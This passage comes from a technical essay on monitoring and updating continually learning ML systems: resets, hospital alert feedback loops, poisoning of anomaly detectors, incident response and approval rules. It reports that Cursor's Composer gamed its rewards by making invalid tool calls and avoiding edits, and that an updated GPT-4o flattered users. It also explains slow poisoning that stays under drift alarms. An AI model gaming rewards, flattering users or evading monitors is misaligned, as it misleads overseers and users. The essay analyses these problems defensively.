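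*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) triggers resets when the entropy or the distribution of the predictions departs from its recent range. On the medium runs, the best version averaged 44.2%, against 41.6% for RDumb. Most of the gain came when corruptions changed fastest, where a fixed schedule should do worst. Blending the current weights with the original ones instead of fully restoring them gave almost no average gain over RDumb, so the benefit of partial resets may depend on which weights they restore. The paper is weak evidence because its figures for the average improvement are inconsistent.

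### What a reset discards

A full reset removes useful adaptation along with the errors. In one of Lim and colleagues' experiments, about 40% of RDumb's resets reduced accuracy, by an average of 11.6 percentage points over the next ten batches. After a drop, the model needed an average of 214 batches to recover, more than a fifth of the time until the next reset. When partial resets reduced accuracy, the average drop was 2.5 points and recovery took 32 batches.

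The loss of accumulated learning matters most when conditions recur. On the four corruptions that returned 20 times, ROID with full periodic resets barely improved, from 35.6% on the first visit to 35.8% on the last. Without resets it improved from 35.3% to 38.0%, and with partial resets and the penalty against forgetting it improved from 35.7% to 43.0%. CoTTA, which failed on CCC, rose from 18.8% to 37.2% here. Whether accumulated learning helps or harms therefore depends on the stream as well as the method.

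A learner can also store what it has learned about each condition and restore it when that condition returns. *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a system that adapts through a list of 2,304 numbers and saves a copy of the list when it detects a shift. Each copy is about 0.009 megabytes, so 1,000 copies would need less than 10 megabytes. Recognising which stored condition has returned is difficult. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) warns of negative transfer, in which knowledge from one condition makes adaptation to a dissimilar one worse.

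For a fraud filter, which version to restore matters as much as when to restore it. In the photograph experiments, the original model is a safe starting point because the correct labels never change. But after a lasting change in fraud, restoring the original filter would bring back the 30% error rate. A copy saved last December may be a better starting point this December, but the team should first check it on recent labelled payments, because the fraud may be different even if the holiday shoppers are back.

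## When the data depend on the learner or on an attacker

The calculations so far treat changes in the world as independent of the system, but the system often causes part of the change. Doctors treat the patients that an alert flags, users reward the answers they like, and anyone who can send data to a learner can choose what to send.

### An alert that prevents what it predicts

Suppose a hospital alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. The doctors treat all 100, which prevents deterioration in 20 of the 40. The records show 20 deteriorations, so the alert's precision looks like 20% instead of 40%. A monitor with a 40% baseline will raise an alarm, although the alert is as accurate as before and is helping patients.

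But the hospital would have recorded the same 20 deteriorations if only 20 of the flagged patients had been at risk and the treatment had done nothing, so it can't rule out this worse explanation from its records.

Retraining on the misleading records makes the model wrong, because it then estimates a 20% risk for such patients. If the hospital flags patients at 30% or more, the new model no longer flags this group, nobody treats them, and 40 in every 100 deteriorate. Retraining on those newer records restores the 40% estimate, and the alerts return. The model can alternate between the two estimates indefinitely even though the illness never changes, and a drift detector may raise an alarm at every switch.

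The error is harder to see if doctors treat more patients as the predicted risk rises. Suppose they treat a share of these patients equal to the predicted risk p. The recorded rate is then 0.4 × (1 − 0.5p), and with repeated retraining p settles at about 33%, where it equals the recorded rate. A monitor that compares predictions with recorded outcomes then raises no alarm, although the risk without treatment is still 40%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) traces this kind of miscalibration to the extra causal path that a score creates once it drives interventions.

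Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied how large the effect is for a real alert system, CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. The hospital's data most resembled a simulation in which alerts saved 10% of the patients who would otherwise have deteriorated. In the example above, that would lower the apparent precision only from 40% to 36%. Each retraining changed the AUROC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time.

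Colacci and colleagues suggest removing from the retraining data patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since treatment may have changed their outcome. This may help with ranking, but it can distort the predicted probabilities. In the example, it would delete 80 of the 100 flagged patients and leave only the 20 who deteriorated, so the model would learn that such patients always deteriorate. The AUROC depends only on ranking, so it could improve even as the probabilities became far too high.

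### Errors that come true

A wrong prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicted. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, give the example of an intensive-care model that wrongly marks a patient as terminally ill. The doctors switch to palliative care, the patient dies, and the recorded death matches the prediction. The next update then reinforces the error. This distorts monitoring in the opposite direction from the hospital alert, because a harmful model can appear stable or even improving when checked against recorded outcomes.

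The simulation used about 31,000 intensive-care records. A model that predicted death within 48 hours was trained on each year's data in turn and tested on the next year's. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death, the survivor's label in the training data was changed to "died". This is a worst case, in which staff follow every prediction and every false alarm leads to the patient's death.

The threshold for raising an alert mattered a great deal. The threshold with the best initial F1 flagged 19% of the patients who would have survived, but one that flagged 9% performed better on average after the first few years. At a false-positive rate of 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, a simple linear method, because the network could fit the corrupted labels more closely. At 10%, there was no clear difference.

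Forgetting old data made the problem worse. On a second data set, about incomes, update frequency made no significant difference as long as the model kept all its past data, but frequent updates did much more damage with a sliding window. A sliding window eventually discards all the data from before the model's release, the only data its predictions can't have affected.

Leaving every flagged patient out of the updates was the crudest remedy and the most effective one on the hospital data. Methods for finding individual corrupted labels did poorly, and none did better than chance on a set of credit data. Leaving out flagged patients also prevents the model from learning anything new about the patients it already classifies as at risk, a drawback the simulation may understate.

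The equivalent mistake for a fraud filter would be to record every blocked payment as fraud. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the genuine ones. The records then contain 999 false fraud labels and 100 true ones, so about 91% of the fraud labels are wrong.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) covers the more general case of models whose outputs replace human labels in later training data. Retraining could make such models more useful but amplify their biases. The paper derives an upper limit on this amplification for models that stay calibrated, and finds that models whose outputs resemble random samples tend to be more stable. For example, suppose 40% of a certain kind of payment is fraudulent. A filter that gives each payment the more likely label marks them all "genuine", and a filter trained on those labels learns that this kind is never fraudulent.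 A filter that labelled a random 40% as fraud would make more mistakes on individual payments but would keep the right proportion in the later training data.

### Monitoring the patients nobody treated

Counting only untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment can't have changed, may not correct the hospital's figures, because doctors don't choose whom to treat at random. Suppose they treat the 60 flagged patients who look sickest, 32 of whom would have deteriorated without treatment. Eight of the other 40 deteriorate, so the measured precision is again 20%. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, explain that the bias runs the other way for patients the model doesn't flag, making its negative predictions look more reliable than they are.

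Inverse propensity weighting is a standard causal adjustment for this. It weights each untreated patient by one divided by the probability that such a patient goes untreated. If doctors leave one in ten patients of some kind untreated, each untreated patient of that kind counts as ten. The analyst has to know these probabilities, and the method becomes very unreliable when they are close to zero.

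Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, avoid the weights by asking a narrower question. Among untreated patients with the same predicted risk, has the rate of deterioration changed? An ordinary monitor can answer this if either of two assumptions holds:

- The choice of treatment depends only on the prediction and on other recorded facts that the monitor also takes into account.
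- Doctors also use unrecorded information, but the bias this causes stays constant.

The second assumption works because a constant bias cancels out. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 40% really have that risk, but only 30% of the untreated ones deteriorate because doctors spot and treat the sicker ones. If the untreated rate rises to 40%, the risk for the whole group must also have risen by ten points, to 50%.

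Neither assumption is safe if doctors change how they use the model, for example by starting to distrust it and relying more on their own judgement. When Feng and colleagues simulated such a change at the same time as a real decline in the model's performance, the monitor's chance of detecting the decline dropped by 30%.

Too much trust can delay or prevent detection. In the 2024 version of the study, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated declines that were worst for high-risk patients. Alarms generally came later as trust rose, because doctors left fewer high-risk patients untreated. At the highest level of trust, a CUSUM with inverse propensity weights detected nothing, even though it used the exact treatment probabilities. However, greater trust made little difference in a simulation where the decline affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally.

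They also applied their monitor to records of 2,434 patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. With a frozen model, the monitor raised an alarm in late 2020. They retrained a second model after every ten observations, reserving 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring so that no outcome was used both to retrain the model and to test it. The monitor for this model raised no alarm, and the model's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59.

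This is weaker support for retraining than it looks. The change seems to have begun in May 2020, but monitoring of the retrained model started only in October, after a set-up period that began in July 2019, so the monitor had little chance of detecting its onset. An AUROC of 0.59 is also not far above guessing. The researchers replayed old records, so the model's predictions never influenced treatment, and the test did not include the feedback that the method is meant to handle.

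### What a hold-out costs

If doctors treat nearly every high-risk patient, no adjustment can recover what would have happened without treatment. A hospital can instead use a randomised hold-out, which withholds the alert for a few patients chosen at random. Their doctors still treat them as they see fit, so the hold-out measures the risk under ordinary care, which is usually what the hospital needs to know.

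We can estimate the harm a hold-out would do in the example. Distinguishing a precision of 40% from 20% takes about 54 flagged patients, by the formula given earlier for random audits. If the alert saves half of those who would deteriorate, withholding it from 54 patients leads to about 11 avoidable deteriorations. If it saves only 10%, as in the simulation closest to CHARTwatch, withholding it leads to about two. A hold-out therefore does more harm the more effective the alert is. It is easier to justify before anyone knows whether the alert helps than after a trial has shown that it does.

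A small hold-out also takes a long time to fill. If the hospital has 100 alerts a month and withholds 5% of them, it needs almost 11 months to reach 54 patients, and a continually updated model will have changed many times by then. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, note that repeating a randomised trial for every update would be expensive and slow.

Adam and colleagues suggest a less harmful check, in which doctors record their opinion for a random fraction of patients before they see the prediction and again immediately afterwards. The difference shows how much the model influences the doctors, but not what the outcome would have been without treatment. A fraud team has an easier choice because the cost is money. It can let a few flagged payments through at random and cap the amounts, so it can decide in advance how much it is willing to lose.

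### The GPT-4o update

User feedback creates a more direct loop, since users rate a learner's answers and the learner then trains on those ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

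OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made its model more sycophantic. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

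An invented example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal's weight falls to 60% and that of user ratings rises to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

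OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had seemed to like the model.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn good ratings would tend to do well whether its answers were sound or merely pleasing. The testers' unease didn't come from user ratings. Monitoring a system that learns from users requires at least one measure that users' approval can't raise.

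By 27 April, early use and internal signals had made the problem clear, and OpenAI began to restore the earlier version the next day. The explanation comes from OpenAI, which calls it an early assessment. User ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that separates their effect from the effects of the other changes.

### New versions every few hours

GPT-4o had received only five major updates in about a year, which left time for people to test each one. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a much faster cycle, about five hours long, at Cursor, which makes a code editor. In each cycle, the developers collect billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with Composer, Cursor's model for writing and editing code. They turn users' reactions into rewards and adjust all the model's weights. They then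 test the new version and release it if they find no significant decline.

In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small but plausible, and the company had an interest in reporting them.

The developers also report two ways the model exploited its rewards. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file. At first, the training system discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided the bad reward for failing. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The fault resembles the label problems described earlier, since the learner's behaviour determined which of its failures entered the data.

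The second fault arose because part of the reward depended on the quality of edits. Composer couldn't lose that reward for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This fault was subtler than the first, because some of the questions were presumably useful and no single conversation would have proved that anything was wrong. It appeared in monitoring as a fall in the share of responses that contained edits, and the developers changed the reward to stabilise that share.

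Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use than in simulations, because real users want to get things done. This is reasonable for code, which often visibly works or fails, but less convincing for advice or conversation, where the GPT-4o update pleased its first users. The argument also assumes that the reward reflects what users want, and in both faults it did not.

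Results from Tab, an older Cursor model, show why a monitor should track how often a model acts as well as how often users approve. Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect data for the next. Cursor reports that one new version made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Users probably benefited from fewer interruptions, but someone looking only at the acceptance rate would infer a much larger gain in useful suggestions.

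### Patient attackers and moving baselines

Poisoning is an attempt to change a learner by controlling some of the data it learns from. The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post offensive messages. Some of these messages repeated what users had told it to say, so Tay is a less clear example of poisoning than its fame suggests.

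Tay failed suddenly and publicly, but a patient attacker can keep each change too small to trigger an alarm. Suppose a monitor compares the average payment from new accounts with the previous week's average and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 5%. A rise of 4% a week never triggers it, but after 26 weeks the average is 2.8 times its original value. If the learner has adapted along the way, its error rate may not have risen. Comparing each week with a baseline fixed at the start would have triggered an alarm in the second week, when the total rise was about 8%.

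*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examines poisoning of a detector that looks for anomalies in the traffic of large computer networks. The detector uses principal component analysis to learn how traffic normally varies, and flags departures from that pattern as possible attacks. An attacker who can influence the training data can therefore widen what counts as normal before the real attack begins. The defence replaces the standard analysis with a more robust one, on which extreme values have less influence, just as they have less influence on a median than on a mean. If 95 payments are for €40 and five are for €1,000, the mean is €88 but the median is €40.

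Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyse a simpler detector mathematically. It keeps a running centre of the data and flags any item more than a distance r from that centre. They find that an unconstrained attacker can poison the detector effectively, but that suitable external constraints set a strict upper limit on what the attacker can achieve.

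A short calculation shows how a constraint on the attacker's share of the data can work. Suppose a fraction ν of the items that update the centre come from an attacker, who always pulls in the same direction. Honest items have a fixed average. Once the centre has moved a distance x away from that average, the attacker's items pull it outwards by at most νr per item on average, and the honest ones pull it back by (1 − ν)x. The two balance at

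x = r × ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can therefore move the centre by at most about 5% of r, however long the attack lasts. With 20% the limit is 25% of r, and with 50% it is r. Beyond that point the limit no longer holds, because the detector starts to reject typical honest items as anomalies, so they no longer pull the centre back.

Kloft and Laskov also consider a limit on the false-positive rate. As the centre moves away from honest data, more honest items fall outside the boundary, so an operator who monitors the false-positive rate can stop the learning before the centre moves very far.

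### Limiting what an attacker can change

The calculation shows why teams limit the influence of each source. A fraud team could let no merchant supply more than 1% of the items in an update, however many payments it handles. The cap fails if an attacker can easily open 50 merchant accounts, so the team has to apply it to something that is hard to create in bulk, such as a verified owner. The cap also reduces the influence of large honest merchants, making the learner somewhat less accurate for their customers.

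Fixed baselines, including frozen reference models, stop small changes from disappearing into a moving average, but they can't show whether the accumulated change is an attack.

Trusted test items give more direct evidence of damage. They work like the fixed set of old payments used to detect collapse, but the team must also check each item's origin and label and keep it out of the training data. An attacker who can influence only the live stream can't change these items, but an attack on one kind of payment may barely change the overall score. If that kind makes up 1% of all payments, a random test set of 300 contains only about three of them. The team should include more of the payments that an attacker would most like to get through.

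The team also needs to know how much poisoned data an attack would require. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates, for three common anomaly detectors, the expected minimum number of poisoned items before a real attack passes as normal. If that number is 5,000 and the caps limit an attacker to ten items a day, the poisoning would take about 500 days, and the team can plan its checks accordingly.

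### When honest change looks like an attack

The poisoned items in that study are carefully crafted but benign, and the study accurately describes the result as concept drift. The distribution has changed, so a detector that reports drift is right, whatever the motive behind the change.

Suppose 500 new customers a day begin to buy small gift cards from one shop, and every payment turns out to be genuine. The shop may be running a promotion, or a gang may be making honest purchases so that the filter learns to accept a pattern the gang plans to use later for fraud. If the payments and their labels are the same in both cases, no calculation that uses only these data can distinguish them. More data of the same kind won't help, for the same reason that unlabelled payments can't reveal a change in p(y|x).

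The speed of a change and its concentration in a few accounts can suggest an attack, but neither proves one. A change that comes from a handful of linked accounts is more suspicious than one spread across thousands of customers, though a popular new shop also starts with a concentrated group of customers. An attacker who knows which clues the team uses can try to imitate ordinary growth, but this takes more accounts or more time.

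The team needs evidence from outside the stream to decide. It can ask the shop whether it is running a promotion, or check whether the new accounts share an owner. While it waits, it can keep the gift-card payments out of the model's updates and continue to score them with the current version. This causes a few days of extra false alerts if the customers are honest, but it prevents an attacker from using the payments to train the model.

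## What to do after an alarm, and who may change the model

An alarm shows that a measurement has crossed a limit, but not why. The cause matters because the wrong response can make things worse. For example, if a bug sets the country codes on payments to zero and the fraud team retrains its filter on those payments, the new model will fit badly once somebody fixes the bug.

### Finding the cause

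Four checks separate the likeliest causes. The quickest comes first, and the last needs fresh labels.

1. Check the data feed. Look for missing fields, impossible values and changed units, and find out whether anyone has just released new software. Check the labels too, because if the import of chargebacks fails, frauds will enter the training data as genuine payments.
2. Check the learner. Run the live version and an earlier one on a fixed set of old payments and on the most recent labelled ones. If the live version does worse on both, its updates are probably at fault.
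3. Check the inputs. Compare recent payments with a suitable earlier period, such as the same weeks last year. If the mix has changed, virtual drift is possible.
4. Check how outcomes depend on inputs. Get labels for a small random sample and compare the error rates for payments of the same kind. If payments that look alike now have different outcomes, the drift is real.

The second and fourth checks can use the same labels. Suppose the team audits 40 random payments and the live filter gets 12 wrong, while last month's version gets only four of those 12 wrong and no others. That leaves eight payments that only the live filter got wrong. If the two versions were equally good, the chance that all eight errors would be the live filter's is 1 in 256, so the learner is the most likely cause. If last month's version had also been wrong on about 12, drift would be the better explanation.

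Some shifts will escape all four checks. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* points out that the facts defining an affected subgroup are often unmeasured or unidentified. Causes can also combine, as when real drift leads a learner to make bad updates.

| Likely cause | First response | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken feed | Freeze the learner | Repair the feed and remove faulty items from the training data |
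| Virtual drift | Leave the model running | Get labels for the kinds of payment that have become common, and retrain if the model does badly on them |
| Real drift | Send the riskiest payments to a person | Retrain on labels from after the change |
| Learner failure | Freeze, then roll back or reset | Find the updates that did the damage |
| Unclear | Send the riskiest payments to a person | Collect more labels |

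### What the responses cost

Freezing a learner stops its updates but keeps the model in service. It takes effect immediately and is easy to undo, so it is a good first step when the data or the updates look wrong. It is a poor response to real drift. With prompt labels, a filter with a recovery constant of τ = 100 makes about 20 extra mistakes in total after the change in fraud, while a frozen filter makes 200 extra mistakes every day.

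Many organisations may be unable to stop a system quickly. In a poll by ISACA, an association of IT audit and security professionals, 56% of respondents did not know how fast they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do so within an hour (*AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, 2026).

Handing decisions to people limits the damage whatever the cause, but it takes a lot of staff time. At five minutes each, reviewing all 1,000 daily payments would take 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. The team therefore has to choose in advance which payments people will review, such as the largest ones. Sometimes users have to switch a model off completely. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions a widely used sepsis alert that was switched off during the COVID-19 pandemic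 because it could not adapt to the changed patient population.

Retraining is the lasting remedy for real drift, but it needs labels from after the change. If ordinary labels take 30 days and an audit reveals the drift on day three, nearly all the labelled payments predate the new kind of fraud. A model retrained that day would be little better than the one it replaced, so people have to handle the new fraud until enough recent labels arrive.

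### When an older version is no help

A rollback puts a saved earlier version back into service. It suited the GPT-4o update because the fault lay in the new version and the previous one was only days old. Like a reset, it works badly when the world has changed since the team saved the old version.

For example, the fraud filter's error rate jumps from 10% to 30% when the fraud changes, then falls to 12% as the filter learns the new fraud. A bad update later raises it to 20%. Restoring the version saved just before that update would bring the rate back to 12%, but restoring one from before the fraud changed would raise it to 30%. The team therefore needs several saved versions to choose from.

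*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths from patients treated before vaccination, which would dangerously overestimate the risk once most people had the vaccine. A hospital that restored such a model to undo a bad update would replace the update's errors with overestimates of risk.

A rollback also leaves the cause of the damage in place. If corrupt or poisoned items damaged the learner, the restored version will train on them again unless the team removes them first.

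### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, a possible replacement runs beside the live model, as a reference model does, and nobody acts on its outputs.

Shadow running can save many labels. Two versions can differ in error rate only because of the payments on which they disagree, and when there are only two possible answers, exactly one version is right on each of those payments. If they disagree on 500 of 10,000 payments, the team needs labels for only those 500. If the candidate is right on 300 of them, its error rate is (300 − 200)/10,000, or one percentage point, lower than the live version's, with a typical chance error of about 0.2 points.

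The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is considering shadow deployment for devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of possible clinical evidence, from tests on old patient data, through shadow deployment, to randomised studies.

But a shadow model affects nobody, so the trial can't show how people would react to it. A doctor might ignore its alerts, or a blocked customer might try again with another card. Staged release tests these reactions by giving the new version to a small random share of users before everyone else. Suppose labels take 30 days and the new filter has an error rate of 30%. It would make 6,000 extra mistakes before the first labels arrived if it were released to everyone, but 60 if it were released to 1% of customers. The first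 few days' labels from that 1% would be enough to reveal the problem.

Both methods work best when the candidate version stays fixed during the trial. If it keeps learning, the model released to everyone will differ from the one that passed the trial. The team can freeze the candidate for the trial, but if labels arrive late, it will be at least a month out of date on release.

### Setting the alarm threshold by cost

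A team can choose a threshold by adding up what false alarms and late alarms cost. For the CUSUM detector, let F be the cost of a false alarm, c the extra cost per payment while a fault goes unnoticed, and ρ the chance that a fault begins at any given payment. False alarms cost at most F/γ per payment, where γ is the guaranteed mean number of payments before a false alarm. For a jump from 10% to 30% error, the delay is about ln γ/0.154 payments. The total cost per payment is therefore

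F/γ + ρ × c × ln γ/0.154,

which is lowest at

γ = 0.154 × F/(ρ × c).

The threshold should be higher when faults are rare or investigations are expensive, and lower when mistakes are costly. In an invented example, a false alarm costs €600 in analysts' time and each extra mistake costs €50. The jump adds 0.2 mistakes per payment, so c is €10 per payment. With four faults a year and 1,000 payments a day, ρ is 1/91,250. The best γ is then about 840,000.

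| γ | Threshold (ln γ) | False alarms, per year | Late detection, per year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | €21,900 | €2,400 | €24,300 |
| 100,000 | 11.51 | €2,190 | €3,000 | €5,190 |
| 840,000 | 13.64 | €260 | €3,550 | €3,810 |
| 10,000,000 | 16.12 | €20 | €4,200 | €4,220 |

Rough estimates are good enough, since halving or doubling the best γ raises the total by only about 2%. Large errors raise it much more when γ is too low than when it is too high. Because CUSUM's guarantee is conservative, the best threshold is somewhat lower than the table's value. A team can find it more precisely by replaying old payments and letting the learner update during the replay, to account for masking.

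The calculation also assumes that labels arrive immediately. A 30-day wait adds 30,000 payments to each detection delay, which costs €1.2 million a year whatever the threshold. Auditing 40 random payments a day, with the restarting bet described earlier, would detect the jump in just over three days. The faults would then cost about €130,000 a year before detection, and the audits, at €5 per label, would cost another €73,000. In this example, getting labels faster would save far more than improving the threshold.

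### A test of drift-triggered updates in hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested detection and retraining together on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018, then replayed the period from March 1, 2019 to August 31, 2020 as if the model were in use.

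Their detector needed no labels. It used maximum mean discrepancy to compare the model's outputs for recent patients with those for earlier ones. It found shifts between age groups, between sources of admission and after changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. For patients with respiratory diseases, the changes in testing lowered the model's AUROC by 0.12. An upgrade of a third blood test at two hospitals caused no detectable shift. The detector also found no shift for the pandemic period as a whole, but a rolling 14-day window revealed shifts in April 2020, during the first wave.

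Retraining after a detected shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings used the previous 60 days of data, and longer training led to forgetting and overfitting (fitting chance details of the training data). Retraining on all patients also worked better than retraining only on those the model had classified correctly or marked as likely to die.

Subasri and colleagues' headline result is hard to accept as it stands. They report that drift-triggered updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the locked model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Yet the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups they describe, on test data from 2019 and 2020. The figure may be a misprint, or the comparison may differ in a way the article doesn't explain. The researchers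 also appear to have tuned the updating settings on the same 18 months they used for the comparison, which would favour their method.

In another of their experiments, fine-tuning a model on more and more data from community hospitals consistently worsened its performance at academic hospitals. A repair for one group can harm another, so a team that retrains after an alarm also needs to test the new version on the groups that were doing well.

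### How approved updates can add up to a decline

Approval rules often allow a small loss, because test results are noisy and an update may have other benefits, such as lower running costs. If each version may be up to one percentage point worse than the last, ten approved updates can add up to a ten-point loss. At Cursor's pace of one version about every five hours, that could happen in two days.

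The same problem, which statisticians call bio-creep, arises in drug trials when researchers compare each new drug only with its predecessor. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for a diagnostic model. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. They defined an update as acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five points and at least one improved.

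In one simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one candidate to the next. Each step is acceptable, but after two steps both measures are 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, candidates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved model, averaged over 50 runs.

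| Approval policy | Slow decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, and limit bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new version with the last approved one failed in the first simulation. It approved nearly ten versions, counting the original, and specificity fell from 78.7% to 71.9%. Comparing each new version with the original failed in the second simulation, because a model that had improved a lot could lose most of its gains and still pass. Only the last policy did well in both simulations. It keeps the expected number of bad approvals within any 15 rounds to at most 0.2 by making each test stricter when many tests are under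 way.

Feng and colleagues conclude that this protection has little downside. That is true of the final models, but the stricter policy can take longer to reach them. When the developer retrained on a growing data set, approving everything gave an average sensitivity of 92.2% over the run, compared with 82.5% under the stricter policy. The final models were almost equally good (95.8% and 95.2%).

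The guarantee also assumes that the patients don't change. In a simulation where the candidates' relative quality rose and fell over time, the strict policy approved bad updates at moments when they looked good. Its average sensitivity was 68.7%, below the 71.2% from never updating. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), therefore looks for approval policies that control errors when the distribution shifts.

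A fraud team can reduce the risk of missing a gradual decline by comparing each candidate model with both the current version and a much older one on the same recent payments. By the formula for random audits, distinguishing an error rate of 11% from 10% takes about 10,000 labels, but distinguishing 20% from 10% takes only 133. If ten updates each add one percentage point of error, the total increase is therefore much easier to detect than any single step.

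Feng and colleagues doubt that any automatic policy can both approve good updates quickly and control errors indefinitely. They suggest that experts review the system thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy between reviews.

### Who may authorise a change

An update is authorised if it stays within limits the responsible people set beforehand. A monitor can check authorisation separately from performance. The team records each version's training data, update method, test results and approver, and the monitor raises an alarm if a version in service has no complete record. An unauthorised update may well improve the error rate, but the team still needs to investigate it.

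If a model updates after every payment, people can approve its update rule and limits, since they can't approve every version. The limits could be, for example, a maximum learning rate, a fixed list of inputs and an error rate of at most 12% on trusted test payments. A person must decide whether to allow any update outside those limits.

US rules for medical devices follow a similar idea. When Feng and colleagues wrote in 2019, the FDA had approved only locked algorithms, and each later update needed its own review. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The plan has three parts:

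- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The previous version of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says that a plan's methods should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Its recommendations are not binding, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has since posted its own guidance on such plans for software, to help harmonise national rules (Medmarc, *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2026).

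It is unclear whether any authorised medical device now learns continuously in use. An authorised plan may cover only occasional updates that the manufacturer trains and tests before release, so it is not evidence that a device learns continuously.

Many medical devices that use generative AI rely on another company's model, which the supplier may update after the device goes on sale (National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*). The device can therefore change without any decision by its manufacturer. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices, with public comments open until October 19. The paper sets no requirements, but it raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own (National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*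 (2026)). AI is also among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The EU's AI Act deals with continued learning directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Three of its provisions matter most here:

- Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that go on learning in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs.
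- Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. For systems that go on learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.
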